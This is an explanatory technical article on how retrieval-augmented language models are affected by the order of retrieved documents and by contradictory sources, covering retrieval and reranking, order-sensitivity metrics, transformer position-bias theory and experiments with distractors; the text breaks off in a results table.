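# Sensitivity of retrieval-augmented language models to document order and contradictory sources

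## How retrieved documents reach the model, and how sensitivity is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Before the model answers, a search step fetches documents related to the question, and the system copies them into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Search assistants that answer with links to web pages work this way, and so do many company chatbots that answer from internal files. RAG exists because the information stored in a model is fixed when training ends. As Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a model cannot answer from a client's files or yesterday's news unless someone supplies them.

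A retrieval-augmented language model can give a different answer when the same documents appear in a different order. When the documents contradict each other, it may repeat a false claim or present one version without mentioning the other. A "document" here is any single retrieved text in the prompt, whether a whole page or one passage.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks in which year the lighthouse at Marrow Bay opened. The place is invented, and the true answer is 1874.

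A retriever first gives every document in its collection a score for this question. There are two common ways to do it. BM25, an older formula that is still in wide use, scores a document by the words it shares with the question. A dense retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers (vectors) and compares those. Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the dense version as

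$$R(q) = \text{Top-}k_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \langle f_q(q), f_d(d) \rangle$$

where $f_q$ and $f_d$ are the programs that produce the vectors for the question $q$ and the document $d$, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The system keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores. This is fast, because it can compute the document vectors long before anyone asks anything. It is also rough, since no step has yet processed the question and the document together.

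A second, slower model, the reranker, then takes the question and one document as a pair and returns a single relevance score, $g(q,d)$. Running it over a whole collection would take too much computation, so the system runs it only on the retriever's best candidates, which numbered 20 in Ammann and colleagues' set-up and 25 in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025). The system sorts these candidates by the new score and keeps the top few. Cuconasu and colleagues used lists of five and ten documents, after finding that longer lists mostly added irrelevant text.

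For the lighthouse question, the five survivors might look like this (all scores invented):

| Document | Content | Retriever score | Reranker score | Place in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, county archive | Keepers first lit the lamp in 1874 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1 |
| B, travel site | The lighthouse opened in 1847 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 2 |
| C, newspaper | Repairs to the lighthouse in 1921 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 3 |
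| D, guidebook | Height and colour of the tower | 0.77 | 0.22 | 4 |
| E, ferry company | Timetable for Marrow Bay | 0.70 | 0.05 | 5 |

The last step before generation is plain concatenation. The system joins the question and the documents into one long text, $x = [q; d_1; d_2; \dots; d_r]$, and the model produces its answer $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each token depending on everything before it:

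$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

*RAGSmith* (2025) calls this "vanilla RAG", and Tang and colleagues describe concatenation as the default. RePlug, an alternative in their review, runs the model once per document and combines the resulting probabilities, so it never places the documents in sequence. This takes more computation and needs access to the model's output probabilities.

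The order A, B, C, D, E comes from the reranker's scores, in which A leads B by 0.01. Without a reranker, the order would be C, B, A, D, E. A different reranker, or a newer version of the same one, could easily put the travel site first. The prompt template also affects how close the top-ranked document is to the question. Ammann and colleagues place the question before the documents, so the top-ranked document comes directly after it. Cuconasu and colleagues place the question at the end, so the same ranking puts the top document furthest from it. The person asking controls none of this, a point that Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) make about deployed systems generally in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. In agentic RAG, where the model decides when to search and what for, the sequence of searches can also affect the order.

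### What the scores leave out

Both steps score each document separately, so neither can detect that A and B give different years. A and B receive almost the same score because both are about exactly what the user asked.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrievers score a document that supports a claim higher than a nearly identical one that supports the opposite. To make each pair, a language model rewrote only the supporting passage of the original document. In one case, a sentence about a child's white blood cell count returning to normal became one about the count remaining elevated. This produced about 63,000 pairs. Two dense retrievers scored the original higher in 56 and 52 percent of the pairs they could score, where chance would give 50. BM25 scored it higher in 69 percent, and in 84 percent of the pairs where the edit had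 changed less than 2 percent of the text.

BM25 only matches words, so its better result presumably comes from wording that the edit removed, not from checking facts. The pairs are also imperfect. When two people audited 120 of them, one agreed that the edit had removed support for the original claim in 88 percent of cases, and the other in only 58 percent. Flawed pairs would push any retriever's results towards chance, but they are unlikely to fully explain the dense retrievers' results, because BM25 did better on material from the same collection.

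The vectors may partly explain this. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each of 5,000 facts. The three kinds of sentence overlapped in a single cluster in a small encoder's vectors, and a larger encoder separated them only slightly. A simple linear projection trained to separate them did so well. The vectors therefore contain some information about contradiction that ordinary similarity scoring does not use.

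The usual measures of search quality don't detect the problem either. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a set of five documents can get a perfect nDCG, the standard score for a ranked list, even if one contains a factual error that the others contradict, because nDCG adds up the relevance of individual documents. They also graded twelve rerankers on nine properties, including conflict between documents. Some recent rerankers choose documents as a set, and these did best, but the top one scored just under 46 percent on short-answer questions, and the top result on relations between documents came largely from avoiding repetition.

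### Terms for documents, conflicts and answers

An *answer-bearing document* contains the correct answer. Researchers often call it a "gold document". In the lighthouse prompt, only A does this. A *distractor* looks relevant but does not contain the correct answer. B, C and D are distractors, although the ferry timetable is closer to what Cuconasu and colleagues call a random passage, which has no real connection to the question.

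Distractors differ a good deal in the harm they do. Cuconasu and colleagues use a measure for this called the distracting effect. They give a model the question and one irrelevant document, with the instruction to answer from the document or else return a fixed "no response", and they record the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)$$

The guidebook entry on the tower's height would probably score near zero, but the article on the 1921 repairs could score high because it contains a year. With dense retrievers, over 60 percent of questions had at least one document that scored above 0.8 among the top ten results. The retrieval pipelines that found more relevant documents also returned more distracting ones.

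The *model's memory*, which most papers call "parametric knowledge", is what it can answer from training alone. An experimenter tests this by asking the question with no documents in the prompt. Suppose the model answers 1869.

The prompt now creates two kinds of conflict. Documents A and B support incompatible answers, which is a *conflict between documents*. Both also contradict the model's remembered answer, 1869, which is a *conflict with memory*. These labels don't indicate which answer is correct. Here the memory and B are both wrong, but in another case the memory could be right and every document out of date. Real pages also disagree in less clear-cut ways, for instance when they report opinions.

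Experimenters have to separate the two kinds because, if the model had memorized 1874, it could have given that answer either by weighing A against B or by ignoring both.

A *grounded answer* is one that the supplied documents support. The answer "1847", with a link to the travel site, is grounded but false. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak or the model's confidence is too low. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

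*Position bias* is a model's tendency to give text more or less weight because of where it appears in the prompt. The model may favour text at the start (*primacy*), at the end (*recency*), or at both ends over the middle (the U-shaped curve). *Order sensitivity* is a broader term for any change of answer when the same documents are rearranged, including changes that follow no overall pattern.

### Measuring sensitivity to order

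A set of $n$ documents can be arranged in $n!$ orders. Five documents have 120 orders and ten have 3,628,800, so testing every order of ten documents on a single question would take six weeks at one answer per second. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, tested all 120 orders of five documents and sorted questions by whether the model was right in every order, in some, or in none. For longer lists, researchers have to sample orders.

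Take $N$ questions and $K$ orders of the documents for each. Let $y_{i,k}$ be the answer to question $i$ under order $k$, and let $c_{i,k}$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{i,k}$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}| > 1\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k}\, c_{i,k}$$

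The flip rate is the share of questions that receive more than one answer across document orders, and worst-case accuracy is the share that the model answers correctly in every order. Computing worst-case accuracy exactly requires testing all $n!$ orders of the $n$ documents. A sample of orders can miss one that changes an answer or makes it wrong, so it tends to understate the flip rate and overstate worst-case accuracy.

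An invented test shows why average accuracy isn't enough to measure sensitivity to document order. A model answers ten questions about opening years, first with the documents in one order and then in another. Question 6 is about the Marrow Bay lighthouse.

| Question | Correct | First order | Second order | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | no |
| 2 | 1888 | 1888 | 1888 | no |
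| 3 | 1911 | 1911 | 1911 | no |
| 4 | 1856 | 1856 | 1856 | no |
| 5 | 1930 | 1930 | 1930 | no |
| 6 | 1874 | 1874 | **1847** | yes |
| 7 | 1899 | 1899 | **1889** | yes |
| 8 | 1863 | **1836** | 1863 | yes |
| 9 | 1907 | **1917** | 1907 | yes |
| 10 | 1840 | **1852** | **1848** | yes |

(Wrong answers are in bold.) The model scores seven out of ten in both orders, but half its answers change, so comparing the two totals would miss the effect of order. The flip rate is 50 percent and the average accuracy is 70 percent. Accuracy falls to 50 percent if each question is scored on the worse of its two answers. Question 10 counts as a flip because the answer changed, although it was wrong both times. If two orders each give 70 percent accuracy on ten questions, the flip rate can be anywhere from zero to 60 percent, since at least four questions must be right in both.

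A similar pattern appears in real data on a related problem. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the answer options of multiple-choice questions, without any retrieved documents. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a free answer before a second step matched it to an option. The flip rate fell by 7.6 percentage points, from about 20 percent, and accuracy barely changed. In another, a small Llama model reasoned before answering. Its accuracy became nearly equal across the positions of the correct option, so aggregate position bias almost disappeared, but the model still changed its answer on 53 percent of the questions, compared with 55 percent without reasoning.

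A raw flip rate can overstate the effect of document order, because a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt. This happens because of random choices during generation or variation in the provider's computers. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran the same order six times as a control and subtracted that flip rate from the rate for six different orders. On a set of medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 20 percent of items when the order varied and 11 percent when it stayed the same, so the estimated effect of order was 9 percentage points.

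The measured flip rate also depends on how many document orders are tested. Suppose one order in ten changes the model's answer to a question. Testing two random orders would reveal the difference 18 percent of the time, and testing six would reveal it 47 percent of the time. Flip rates from experiments that test different numbers of orders are therefore not comparable.

Measuring sensitivity also requires deciding what counts as a changed answer. Simple text matching can recognize "1874" and "in the year 1874" as the same answer. For paragraph-length answers, Paruchuri and colleagues had a second model judge each answer correct or incorrect. Compared with counting every difference in wording, this lowered the apparent flip rate by 10 to 90 points, depending on the model and the test. This method would miss the change in question 10 in the table, where one wrong answer replaced another.

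### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical work starts from the model's architecture. It can prove that a certain design must treat positions differently, or explain a pattern already measured, but it can't predict how many answers will change in a particular product.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. The researcher fixes the documents, moves or alters one of them, and attributes any difference beyond ordinary variation between runs to that change. But these experiments are artificial. Cuconasu and colleagues object that the typical test rotates a single relevant passage among irrelevant ones, whereas a real retriever may return several relevant passages or none, with strong distractors near the top. An effect measured in the typical test may be smaller with a real retriever.

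Tests on real web pages use naturally occurring disagreements between sources that also differ in date, style and reliability. This makes it harder to tell which difference affected the model's answer, and sometimes there is no agreed correct answer to score against. Deployed assistants are harder still to study because an outside observer sees the question, the answer and the links, but usually not the prompt. The observer can count unsupported or one-sided answers but cannot reorder the documents and ask again.

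## Why a transformer weighs the same text differently in different positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. Attention is the one step in a layer that moves information between tokens, so one document can affect how the model processes another only through attention.

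In each layer the model computes three vectors for every token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the model turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Token $i$ receives the average of the values $v_j$ under these weights. Training shapes the queries and keys, so the word "opened" in a question can put a large weight on a year in a document.

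The sum stops at $i$ because a *causal mask* limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Text-generating models use this mask because they have to predict each token without access to later ones.

Only the mask makes the formula depend on token order. Without it, shuffling the tokens would reorder the results but leave them otherwise unchanged. Suppose the county archive (1874) comes before the travel site (1847) in the lighthouse prompt. The vectors for the travel site's sentence can then contain information from the archive, including the fact that an earlier document gave another year, but the archive's vectors contain nothing about the travel site in any layer. Swapping the documents reverses this relation. Only tokens that come after both documents, such as those in a final question or the answer, can draw on both.

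The question's position matters for the same reason. A question at the start can affect how the model encodes every document, but if the question comes last, the model has to answer it using document encodings computed without it.

Most models also use a *positional encoding*, which adds information about position to the scores. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the most common kind in open models, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi, a simpler kind, subtracts a penalty $m(i-j)$ from the score that grows with distance. Both tend to favour nearby text, though RoPE does so more weakly.

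The last factor is the *residual connection*, which adds a layer's output to the vector the layer received instead of replacing it, so part of each token's vector reaches the next layer unchanged.

### A four-token example

Take four tokens and two layers, with no positional encoding and no residual connections. Let attention ignore content, so that each token gives equal weight to itself and to every earlier token. Row $i$ of this matrix holds the weights of token $i$:

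$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer the last token has a weight of one quarter on each token, and there is no position bias at all. In the second layer it averages four vectors again, but these are now averages themselves. The first still contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and so on. The last token's weights on the original four tokens are therefore

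$$\begin{aligned}
\text{token 1:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{25}{48} \approx 0.52 \\
\text{token 2:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{13}{48} \approx 0.27 \\
\text{token 3:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{7}{48} \approx 0.15 \\
\text{token 4:}\quad & \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.06
\end{aligned}$$

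Token 1 gets more weight because it is part of all four averages, while token 4 is part of only one. The same text counts about three and a half times as much in the first position as in the third, even though every attention step weighted its inputs equally.

Now add residual connections by letting half of each vector pass through each layer unchanged. One layer becomes $N = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and two layers give

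$$N^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 M + \tfrac14 M^2$$

The bottom row of $M^2$ is the result above, so the new weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{token 1:}\quad & \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{25}{48} \approx 0.26 \\
\text{token 2:}\quad & \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{13}{48} \approx 0.19 \\
\text{token 3:}\quad & \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{7}{48} \approx 0.16 \\
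\text{token 4:}\quad & \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.39
\end{aligned}$$

The weights form a U shape, but only the last token gets the rise at the right end. In a RAG prompt, that token usually belongs to the question or the template, not to a document. If tokens 1 to 3 stand for three documents and token 4 for the end of the question, the documents' weights fall from first to last, so residual connections alone give the last document no advantage. For it to have one, something else has to spread weight backwards from the end of the prompt, such as an encoding that favours nearby text, or training.

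### The mask against distance

In the example attention was uniform. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the pull towards the start does not depend on this. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the total weight of token $i$ on the original token $j$, added up over every route through the layers up to layer $t$. Under the causal mask,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1$$

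where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. With enough layers, all the weight ends up on the first token, whatever the text says. The weights in the attention formula are never exactly zero, so every layer moves a little more weight to token 1. Token 1 can draw only on itself, so none of that weight comes back.

The proof assumes that the matrices producing queries and keys stay bounded in size, and that the product of the matrices producing values stays bounded as layers are added. It covers a network with only attention layers and no residual connections.

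Distance-based encodings work against this pull. For an ALiBi-style penalty, Wu and colleagues' result for the total weight on a token $x$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel $x$ places in the available layers, and it grows with distance. The second, the penalty, shrinks with distance. Their product peaks at about $x^* = t/(e^m-1)$. With $t = 30$ layers, the peak is about 285 tokens back when $m = 0.1$ and about 46 when $m = 0.5$. Doubling the number of layers doubles that distance. If the prompt is shorter than $x^*$, the first token gets the most weight. They found a similar trade-off for RoPE, though the main proof covers only the slowest-rotating part of the encoding.

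In one experiment, small networks had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. The position of the match was random during training, so the data favoured no position. Deeper networks still showed a stronger bias towards early items. Both RoPE and an ALiBi-style penalty reduced this bias, but the ALiBi-style penalty reduced it much more.

The "first token" in these results is often not part of any document. Many models place a marker at the start of every prompt, and it tends to become an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether sinks collect information from the rest of the text. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of four topics a Wikipedia excerpt was about from the vector at each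 position. The classifier did no better than guessing at the positions that received the most attention. The positions that revealed the topic received far less. When the researchers moved the start marker to a later position, the sink moved with it.

A heavy weight on the start of the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the first document. Ruscio and colleagues also found that attention patterns partly reflect absolute position even under RoPE, which is meant to encode only the distances between tokens. Part of the reason is that the sum in the denominator of the attention formula has $i$ terms for token $i$, so it depends on the token's position. But nearly all of this effect was in the first 25 tokens, which in most RAG prompts would not reach the end of the first document, so it can hardly explain why a model treats the second document differently from the fourth.

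### How much each layer mixes

Deep pretrained models do not put all their weight on the first token, so the attention-only theory misses something. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections and let their strength vary between layers. In their model, layer $t$ is

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

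where $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. In the four-token example this share was one half in both layers.

Three results have been proved for networks with a finite number of layers. Under the causal mask, each further layer either moves weight towards the start or leaves it where it is. Smaller values of $\lambda_t$ move weight towards the end, as does any positional encoding that favours recent tokens. The proofs assume that a later token's attention weights lie at least as far towards the end as an earlier token's. Averaged over many texts, real models come close to meeting this condition. In the RoPE models, about 0.4 percent of the comparisons broke it, by tiny amounts.

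For infinitely many layers the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some weight. If it is infinite, everything goes to the first token, as in the attention-only theory. Real networks have a fixed number of layers, but the total amount of mixing still matters, as the four-token example shows when extended to ten layers:

| Layers | Share passed through unchanged | Total mixing | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
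|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | one half | 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | one half | 5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | nine tenths | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Ten layers are enough to destroy the U shape when half of each vector is passed through, but with nine tenths passed through, they give almost the same profile as the original two.

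Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared the theory with ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text. They measured each token's influence by how much a tiny change to it altered the probability of the model's predicted next token. They measured the theory's error as the average distance, as a share of the prompt's length, that weight would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The attention-only theory had an average error of 0.62, and a version with every $\lambda_t$ set to one half had an error of 0.60. With the values of $\lambda_t$ measured in each model, the error fell to 0.09. Most of the measured profiles were roughly U-shaped.

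These prompts were only 256 tokens long. At 2,048 tokens, the new version was still the closest for every model, although for two of the ALiBi models it was only slightly closer than the fixed one half. A prompt with several full web pages would be even longer.

Their intervention test is more convincing than the good fit, which could be a coincidence of shapes. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2, having predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. They predicted the direction correctly in all 24 comparisons, though four changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In one BLOOM model, weaker attention reduced the opening tokens' influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21.

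None of this guarantees a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies their conditions. The last token places almost all its attention on the middle token, which ends up with 84 percent of the weight.

### The profile of an untrained network

The values of $\lambda_t$ came from trained models. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) criticized an earlier version of the theory, arguing that such values cannot separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. He therefore studied networks with random weights.

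Before training, queries and keys are unrelated random vectors, so all scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the tokens before it. These are the attention weights in the matrix $M$ of the four-token example. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector with no preferred direction gives another such vector.

For long prompts Chowdhury derived a formula for the influence at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the prompt and 1 the end. For $H$ layers with a causal mask and no residual connections it is

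$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the predicted influence is the same at every position. With 24 layers, it falls to about $10^{-26}$ halfway through the prompt, compared with 1 if influence were spread evenly. Residual connections add a spike at the final token and greatly raise the influence of the middle. In an untrained 24-layer network with the design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the measured influence at the peak was only about 100 times that at the lowest point. The order of positions by influence closely matched the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and switching off RoPE barely changed it.

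A U shape in influence can therefore exist before a model is trained, but it is the narrow kind, with the right arm on the last token. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that the formula is a special case of their own, one that leaves out content and positional encoding, and that it does not produce the broad profiles they measured in trained models.

In Chowdhury's measurements of the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, training had spread the influence of the end over the last 10 to 15 percent of the prompt, or 200 to 300 tokens out of 2,048. When he joined 300-token passages from different documents without separators, sharp peaks in influence also appeared at the boundaries. This matters for RAG, where the prompt is a series of such passages, because a document's opening words may carry extra influence wherever the document is placed. The valley remained, and the ratio between the highest and lowest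 influence had risen to about 1,000.

### What training adds

A competing explanation is that the cause lies in the training data. In ordinary text, the next word often depends on the last few sentences, but sometimes on something much earlier. A model that learns to use both might give more weight to the beginning and end of its input.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained three networks from scratch, two with the GPT-2 design and one with the Llama 3.2 1B design, on two tasks from research on human memory. Both tasks used lists of 64 random nouns. In the first, the network had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. The networks learned to do this almost perfectly, starting from the beginning of the list. In the second, the network had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and recall was better for items nearer the end.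 When the GPT-2 networks were trained on both tasks together, their recall of the full list became U-shaped. With the same combined training, the Llama network still recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end of the list.

The bias towards the end follows directly from the second task. The bias towards the start is harder to explain, because the first task favoured no position. Salvatore and colleagues tested two other architectures on that task. A recurrent network, which processes text strictly from left to right, also showed the start bias, but T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, did not. The researchers conclude that the start bias depends on both the task and one-directional processing. Switching off the attention layers with strong sinks removed the start bias and barely affected performance on the end-of-list task, although disabling whole layers is a crude test.

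The architectural and training accounts are compatible, and neither is complete alone. The mask and residual connections give a network its starting profile, which training can then strengthen, broaden or flatten. In their small networks, Wu and colleagues found a U shape only when the training data put the correct item at the first or last position and the network used a positional encoding. With the mask alone, networks trained on that data learned to favour the first position but not the last.

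Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a similar position mathematically in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They prove that residual connections can preserve a bias towards the end but do not create one, and that "neither mechanism alone forces a U-shaped profile". They also give conditions under which the shape does appear. In their analysis, influence shifts during training towards positions whose sensitivity fades more slowly than average. Their experiments are small simulations, so their work mainly shows what is possible.

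The accounts differ mainly on how much of this effect training can undo. Chowdhury argues that standard training does not overcome the weak influence of middle positions, because those positions also receive weak learning signals. His evidence comes from the Qwen model, two small GPT-2 models, and a run of only 100 training steps. Results from longer training suggest otherwise. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the Hunyuan-A13B model through additional training on long texts. At first the model had trouble with a planted fact located between 30 and 80 percent of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this trouble eased substantially as training went on. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns influence and the second concerns how well the model predicts a correct answer. A model can get the answer from a weakly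 weighted passage if the signal is still strong enough to use.

The experiments on word lists show that a mixture of demands is enough to produce a U shape, but they don't establish that the text used to train large models contains that mixture in the right proportions.

### From influence to answers

Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work, and Chowdhury says his metric does not measure retrieval accuracy. Influence and accuracy can differ widely in a RAG system because influence scores give the size of an effect but not its direction. If the travel site has a large influence on the lighthouse answer, it may be pushing the model towards 1847, or towards 1874 because the model treats the travel site as the weaker source.

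Content can also outweigh position. In a single attention step, raising a token's score by 3 multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 20, whereas the first position's advantage over the third in the two-layer example was a factor of 3.6. A trained model that has learned to find dates can therefore attend to one in the middle of the prompt if its score is high enough relative to the others. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is, and how accuracy varies with position.

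The theory also cannot be used to predict in advance which positions a particular model will weight most heavily. That depends on the number of layers, the encoding, the amount of mixing and the training, which have opposing effects. Herasimchyk and colleagues could predict the profiles only after measuring $\lambda_t$ inside each model. Outside researchers cannot measure it in closed commercial models because they have no access to the internal values.

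An average profile also does not explain why individual answers flip. In the invented test of ten questions, reordering the documents corrected some answers and spoiled others. A fixed preference for one end could do both if the documents containing the answers were in different positions. But the mask also allows changes that such a preference does not describe, because moving a document alters the context in which the model encodes every document between its old and new positions, and the effect then depends on what the documents say.

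The theory is least able to explain how a model handles contradictions. The ALiBi calculations set the effect of content to zero, and the untrained networks have not learned to respond to content, so both treat "1874" and "1847" as interchangeable tokens. If the archive and the travel site have equal influence, the theory does not predict whether the model will choose one year over the other, report both, or decline to answer.

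## Experiments that move or shuffle the retrieved documents

Researchers usually measure how position affects accuracy by moving the document that contains the answer through the prompt while keeping everything else the same. Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (2023). They used prompts of 10 to 30 documents and questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. One document in each prompt contained the answer, and they tested it at positions about five places apart. The rest were distractors, chosen because they seemed most relevant to the question but contained none of its listed answers.

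In "Lost in the Middle," accuracy was highest when the document containing the answer came at the start or end of the prompt, and lower when it came in between. Much of the theory is meant to explain this U-shaped curve, and the effect is named after the paper's title. The finding only covers long prompts with a single useful document and many distractors.

### Other models, other curves

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with shorter prompts of five and ten documents, which they considered closer to normal use, and tested every position. They also varied the other documents. One version used random passages from Wikipedia. A second used distractors, which were BM25 search results that did not contain the answer. A third used unfiltered search results, so more than one document could contain the answer.

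The three larger models (Llama 2 7B, Solar 10.7B and Mixtral 8x7B) showed significant position bias when the other passages were distractors, but not when they were random. On Natural Questions with five documents, moving the answer-bearing document from first place to last lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45 percent with distractors, but by only 1.16 percent with random passages. The same move raised Mixtral's score by 6.81 percent with distractors and changed it by about 2 percent with random passages. Solar's score fell slightly in both cases.

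This fits how attention works. A random passage gives the model little to attend to, so the model can pick out the answer-bearing document in any position. A distractor on the right subject draws more attention, so a modest advantage from position can determine which document the model uses. Hutter and colleagues found some support for this in Llama 2. In the middle layer, the answer-bearing document received the most attention wherever it was placed among random passages, but this pattern was weaker among distractors. They caution against treating attention as the cause.

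None of the three larger models reliably showed a U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy is lowest when the answer is in the middle. Llama 2 and Solar did worse when the answer came late, while Mixtral did worse when it came early. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one article, Llama 2 did better with the answer in the middle than at either end. TinyLlama, a much smaller fourth model, lost accuracy in nearly every setting when the document containing the answer was not first. The effects were smaller with ten documents than with five, so a longer prompt does not necessarily increase position bias.

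Some later systems also show the U shape. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reports it for retrieval that mixes text and images, where accuracy on an image task was 11 percent higher with the evidence at the end than in the middle. *BERAG* (2026) compared two generations of one model family on 256 questions about images, each with 20 retrieved documents. Qwen2-VL did badly when the document containing the answer was between fifth and twelfth place. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, did better overall but still had a strong bias towards the first four places.

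Most of these prompts use only a small part of the model's maximum input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that earlier position tests had filled less than half of the maximum for models that accept about 8,000 tokens, and less than a tenth for models that accept more than 32,000. The paper measures length as a share of that maximum and finds that positional biases change as inputs approach it. A curve from a test with five short passages may therefore not apply to a prompt that contains several complete reports.

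### Moving a distractor

If position makes a useful document more influential, it should do the same for a harmful one. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers little-known subjects. They classed irrelevant passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 as strong distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones.

First they placed one strong distractor among nine weak ones, with no passage containing the answer, and moved it through the ten positions. The chance that Qwen 2.5 7B answered anyway was between 36 and 44 percent when the strong distractor was at the beginning or end, and between 28 and 34 percent when it was in the middle. The curve was U-shaped, like the one they found when they moved a passage containing the answer through the same kind of list. Each strong distractor had scored above 80 percent as the only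 passage in the prompt, so surrounding it with weak ones roughly halved its effect.

They then put both kinds of passage into prompts of five. The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent, averaged over the three collections.

| Other passages | Answer in place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| One strong distractor in place 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
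| One strong distractor in place 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

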